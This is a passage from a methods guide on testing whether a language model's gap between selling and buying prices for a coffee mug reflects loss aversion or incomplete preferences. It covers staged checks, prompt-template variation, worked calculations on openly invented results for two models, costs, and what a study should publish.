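| 1. Screening | The five checks, in a pilot and then in every condition | The model picks a plainly worse option more than 5% of the time, or opts out of more than 30% of choices where one option is plainly better |
| 2. Price gap | Selling; buying | The two prices are equal, or a cash voucher shows the same gap |
| 3. Nothing owned | Forced choice; choice with an opt-out | The model opts out as widely for the voucher as for the mug |
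| 4. Lost position | The model has lost two mugs, or $20, each with and without an opt-out; Sam has lost them, with an opt-out | Sam's losses change the answers as much as the model's own |
| 5. Ownership, default and market price | Sale by default; purchase by default; a second mug; selling and buying with new market prices | The model lets a sale at five cents go ahead, or its prices follow the market prices |
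| 6. Bets | 20 bets with an even chance of a win or a loss | The model accepts or refuses every bet, or accepts more often as the loss grows |

If stage 1 fails, the researcher has to rewrite the prompts or choose another model. If the buying and selling prices are equal in stage 2, there is no endowment effect to explain. If the model buys at a higher price than it sells, the researcher can continue, but with the predictions for a reversed gap. If stage 3 fails, opt-outs can't count as evidence of incompleteness, and if stage 4 fails, a change in the answers can't count as evidence of loss aversion.

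The screening pilot also measures how much the answers vary when only the random seed changes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) did this by rerunning 200 prompts with a different seed. If two such runs put the mug's switching price 15 cents apart, a 15-cent difference between conditions is not evidence that the condition affected the price.

Faulty templates can distort results more than random variation does. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried five wordings of a multiple-choice exam. One left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. With that template excluded, the wording terms explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. They would have explained 70% if Messing had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong.

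Chawla and colleagues discarded answers that they couldn't match to one of the two options. That is reasonable for a forced choice between jokes, but in this test an answer such as "I can't compare these" may be evidence of incomplete preferences. The plan should give such answers their own category and report how often they occur in each condition.

The templates should also use different verbs. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the prompt can determine whether a model favors items with or without a certain feature. Prompts with decisive or judgmental words produced stronger preferences than those with aesthetic or psychological ones. If every template uses "chooses", the researcher won't know whether "would rather have" gives the same result.

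**Lost position.** The expired-pass test also works with mugs:

> Last week, a random draw gave you two new coffee mugs. The organizers have now taken them back, and you cannot recover them. You own no other mugs and have no cash. You will get either a new coffee mug or $3.50 in cash.

In the other version, the draw gave the model $20. The model now has nothing in either version, so its need for a mug is the same in both.

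**Default.** *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that a model could follow a default closely under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing. Wording that presented the default as optional consistently weakened its effect. The researcher should therefore write the default sentence in several ways and report the results for each. If one wording reverses the price gap and another doesn't, the default's effect depends on the wording as much as on the model.

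*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) estimated λ from bets with a fixed win of $6 and a range of losses. It divided the win by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaged the two ratios. If the model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses $5, λ is (6/5 + 6/4)/2, or 1.35.

Raising the losses in smaller steps gives a more accurate estimate of λ. A chooser with a true λ of 1.58 would score 1.75 if the losses rose by a dollar at a time, and 1.61 if they rose by 50 cents. The method fails if the model never changes its answer. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it refused every bet, so they couldn't identify λ.

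### Five imagined choosers

All five of these choosers sell the mug at $5 and buy it at $2.

- The loss-averse chooser values the mug at $3.16 and has a λ of 1.58, which also applies to payments.
- The incomplete chooser can't rank the mug against any sum from $2 to $5, and keeps the default when undecided.
- The attached chooser values a mug at $2, or at $5 once it owns one like it.
- The default-following chooser values the mug at $3.50 and treats any departure from the default as costing $1.50.
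- The market-quoting chooser asks the shop price of $5 when it sells and offers the second-hand price of $2 when it buys. In other choices it goes by the shop price.

| Test | Loss-averse | Incomplete | Attached | Default-following | Market-quoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns nothing, takes the cash | Above $3.16 | Above $5, undecided from $2 | Above $2 | Above $3.50 | Above $5 |
| Has lost two mugs, takes the cash | Above $5 | Above $5, undecided from $2 | Above $2 | Above $3.50 | Above $5 |
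| Has lost $20, takes the cash | Above $2 | Above $5, undecided from $2 | Above $2 | Above $3.50 | Above $5 |
| Sells when the sale is the default | Above $5 | Above $2 | Above $5 | Above $2 | Above $5 |
| Owns a mug, takes cash over a second | Above $3.16 | Above $5, undecided from $2 | Above $5 | Above $3.50 | Above $5 |
| Win needed to risk losing $10 | $15.81 | $10 | $10 | $13 | $10 |
| Sells and buys when the shop price is $8 and the second-hand price is $3 | $5, $2 | $5, $2 | $5, $2 | $5, $2 | $8, $3 |

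The loss-averse chooser is the only one whose choice depends on what it has lost. After losing two mugs, it takes money instead of getting one back only if offered more than $5, as in the earlier compensation example. After losing $20, it accepts $2 instead of a mug, because every dollar it receives reduces a loss and counts 1.58 times as much.

The attached chooser could look similar if it stayed attached to the mugs after losing them. It would then refuse less than $5 after losing the mugs, but losing cash would not change its choices. The researcher can detect this by comparing both versions with the one in which the model lost nothing.

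The default-following chooser can look loss averse when it can decline a bet. Acting costs it $1.50, so it accepts an even chance of losing $10 only if it could win at least $13.

Real models won't match these columns so neatly. For example, stating a market price could also narrow the range of values that a model with incomplete preferences treats as reasonable. The last row therefore identifies a market-quoting model only if the model's prices rise by most of the increase in the stated market price.

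### The decision rule

The rule uses γ, λ and the price ratio. As before, γ is the top of the undecided range divided by the bottom, both measured when the model owns nothing.

To find λ, the researcher divides each end of the undecided range after the lost mugs by the corresponding end after the lost $20. The researcher then takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, divides it by the geometric mean calculated the same way for Sam's losses, and takes the square root.

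If the model never opts out, the researcher calculates λ from its switching prices in the forced choices. When both causes operate in their simplest form, the price ratio should be about γλ², as the earlier derivation showed.

A sum counts as undecided if the model answers "I don't know" more than half the time, after correcting for how often it gives that answer when one option is plainly better. If $3 and $4 are in the range, adding 25 cents to either option must not change whether they count as undecided.

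For γ and λ, the researcher also needs 95% intervals. These should come from repeatedly resampling whole templates.

| Interval for λ | Interval for γ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.05 | Below 1.25 | Loss aversion, if the coin-toss gamble rules out caution |
| Below 1.05 | Above 1.25 | Incomplete preferences, with stage 5 showing what the model keeps when undecided |
| Above 1.05 | Above 1.25 | Both causes may be present |
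| Below 1.05 | Below 1.25 | Neither, so the researcher turns to the other three choosers |
| Includes 1.05, or γ includes 1.25 | | No conclusion about that cause |

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, so the researcher has to set them in advance. A λ of 1.05 would produce a price ratio of only 1.10, too little to matter when the observed ratio is 2.5. A γ below 1.25 is hard to measure with 50-cent steps.

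The rule leaves out the λ from bets because a model may weigh losses of money and losses of mugs differently. If the lost-position test gives a λ well above 1 and the bets give a λ near 1, the researcher should claim loss aversion only for mugs.

### Two sets of invented results

Models A and B both pass the screening, show no price gap for vouchers and ignore changes in the stated market price.

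| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sells at, buys at | $5.00, $2.00 | $5.00, $2.00 |
| Undecided when it owns nothing | $2.10 to $4.90 | $2.40 to $4.20 |
| Undecided after losing two mugs | $2.15 to $4.95 | $2.80 to $5.00 |
| Undecided after losing $20 | $2.05 to $4.85 | $2.00 to $3.60 |
| Undecided after Sam loses two mugs | $2.15 to $4.90 | $2.45 to $4.25 |
| Undecided after Sam loses $20 | $2.10 to $4.85 | $2.35 to $4.10 |
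| Undecided between cash and a second mug | $2.10 to $4.85 | $2.40 to $4.15 |
| Sells at, buys at, with the default reversed | $2.10, $4.90 | $2.80, $3.60 |
| Largest loss accepted, smallest refused, to win $6 | $5.50, $6.00 | $5.00, $5.50 |

### Model A: a clear result

The researcher first finds the ends of the undecided range. Model A opts out of 4% of choices in which one option is plainly better. After correcting for this, "more than half the time" means a raw opt-out rate above 52%. When the model owns nothing, its raw rate is 46% with a $2 sweetener and 78% with a $2.50 sweetener. A straight line between these points crosses 52% at about $2.10. The rate is above 80% at $3 and $4, then falls from 76% at $4.50 to 46% at $5, crossing 52% at $4.90.

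γ is therefore 4.90/2.10, or 2.33, with an interval from 2.1 to 2.6. The model's own losses move the range by a factor of 1.035 and Sam's by 1.017, so λ is √(1.035/1.017), or 1.01. Its interval runs from 0.98 to 1.04. By the rule, Model A has incomplete preferences.

The researcher can also calculate how much of the gap incompleteness explains. Logarithms turn the product γλ² into a sum, so the share due to γ is ln 2.33/ln 2.5, or about 92%.

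The other stages agree. Reversing the default reverses the gap, so the model keeps the default when undecided. Owning one mug doesn't change how it compares a second with cash, which counts against attachment. The bets give a λ of 1.05. The researcher could write:

Across 20 templates, Model A could not rank a new mug against sums from about $2.10 to $4.90, and it followed the default when undecided. This accounts for about 92% of its price gap on a logarithmic scale. We found no loss aversion large enough to matter for the mug.

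These results don't justify writing that "Model A has incomplete preferences" without naming the goods, or that the model is never loss averse.

### Model B: a mixed result

For Model B, γ is 4.20/2.40, or 1.75, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.0. Model B's own losses move the bottom of the undecided range from $2.00 to $2.80 and the top from $3.60 to $5.00, an average factor of 1.39. Sam's losses move the range by a factor of 1.04. λ is therefore √(1.39/1.04), or 1.16, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. Both intervals are above their thresholds.

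Model B is undecided at $3 and $3.50 whatever it has lost. At $2.50 it ranks the mug above the cash after losing mugs but is undecided after losing $20. At $4 it is undecided after losing mugs but ranks the cash above the mug after losing $20. Loss aversion with complete preferences can't explain why the model remains undecided at $3 and $3.50, and a fixed incomplete ranking can't explain why its answers at $2.50 and $4 depend on what it has lost.

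The two causes together predict a price ratio of 1.75 × 1.16², or about 2.35, compared with the observed 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, incompleteness accounts for 61% of the observed ratio, loss aversion for 32%, and something else for the remaining 7%. These shares are imprecise, since incompleteness could account for 44% to 76% given the interval for γ, and loss aversion for 17% to 47% given the interval for λ.

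The reversed default is a further check. If Model B has both causes, it should let a sale go ahead unless the price is below λ times the bottom of its range, or 1.16 × $2.40 = $2.78, and let a purchase go ahead unless the price is above $4.20/1.16 = $3.62. The observed prices are $2.80 and $3.60, each about two cents from the prediction. Attachment explains the results less well, because losing cash also moves the undecided range, from $2.40–$4.20 to $2.00–$3.60.

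Averages could still mislead, because Model B might be purely loss averse in half of the templates and purely undecided in the other half. Chawla and colleagues found this kind of division in human answers to moral dilemmas. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, favored doctors and executives over them.

The researcher should therefore calculate the results for each template. Suppose 17 of the 20 show both an undecided range and a shift in it, and three show only the range. The researcher could then write:

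Model B could not rank a new mug against sums of about $3 to $3.50, whether it had lost mugs or money. Outside this range, its answers depended on which it had lost. Both incomplete preferences and loss aversion may contribute to its price gap. If the two causes combine as we assume, incompleteness probably accounts for 44% to 76% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

If the division had been ten templates against ten, the researcher should have reported two patterns that depend on wording, and no shares.

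### What it costs and what to cut

With 20 pairs, 20 templates, 2 orders and 10 samples, each condition takes 8,000 answers. Stages 2 to 6 contain 16 conditions, so they take 128,000 answers. At 200 tokens per prompt and $2 per million tokens, the prompts cost about $51. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, at $10 per million, that adds $640. The pilot takes one sample from each of the five development templates in every condition, for a total of 3,200 answers.

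Stopping early saves the most. A researcher who finds no price gap in stage 2 has used only 16,000 answers.

Repeated samples should be cut first. In Messing's multiple-choice exam, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on more questions and then on more wordings. The pairs in our test are fixed points on a price scale, so it makes more sense to add templates.

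| Design | Answers per condition | Independent answers per pair, if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 10 samples | 8,000 | About 83 |
| 20 templates, 2 samples | 1,600 | 50 |
| 40 templates, 2 samples | 3,200 | 100 |

Using 40 templates and 2 samples reduces the total from 128,000 answers to 51,200 and gives more information about each pair. The researcher has to write 20 more templates, which may take longer than running the test.

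The researcher can next drop the offers at $1 and $6, where the pilot will probably show nearly unanimous answers. If the model uses the opt-out sensibly, the two forced-choice conditions in stage 4 can go too. The reversed order, Sam's losses and the known-answer checks should stay, because without them position bias, mere mention or a trained disclaimer could produce the result.

A researcher can also take more samples where the answers vary most. *Position* (2025) recommends making the number of samples proportional to the standard deviation measured in a pilot. An offer that splits the answers evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with 98% agreement has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the first would get about 3.6 times as many samples.

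*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that noise in a small pilot can make this method less efficient than equal allocation. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either answer to an offer. With only two pilot answers, both will be the same half the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the most important offer gets no more samples. Setting a minimum number of samples for every offer avoids this.

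### What to publish

Others should be able to check the result without paying for new answers, even after the model is no longer available. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that developers can retire models or update them silently, so others can audit the work only if the record is complete. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is a good example. Its release lets readers regenerate the paper's scores, statistics, tables and figures offline, and it gives the exact identifier, reasoning settings and query dates for each model.

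For the mug test, the release should include:

- the dated plan with the decision rule, and any departures from it
- every template word for word, including the development templates and any that the researcher dropped
- the exact model version, temperature, token limit, reasoning setting and dates
- every raw answer, including refusals and invalid ones, labelled with its pair, template, order and condition
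- the scores of the possible answers, if the model's weights are public
- the results for each template, and the code that turns raw answers into γ, λ and their intervals

The raw answers matter most because readers can use them to check whether the conclusion still holds under different rules, such as a threshold for λ other than 1.05 or counting a refusal as an opt-out.
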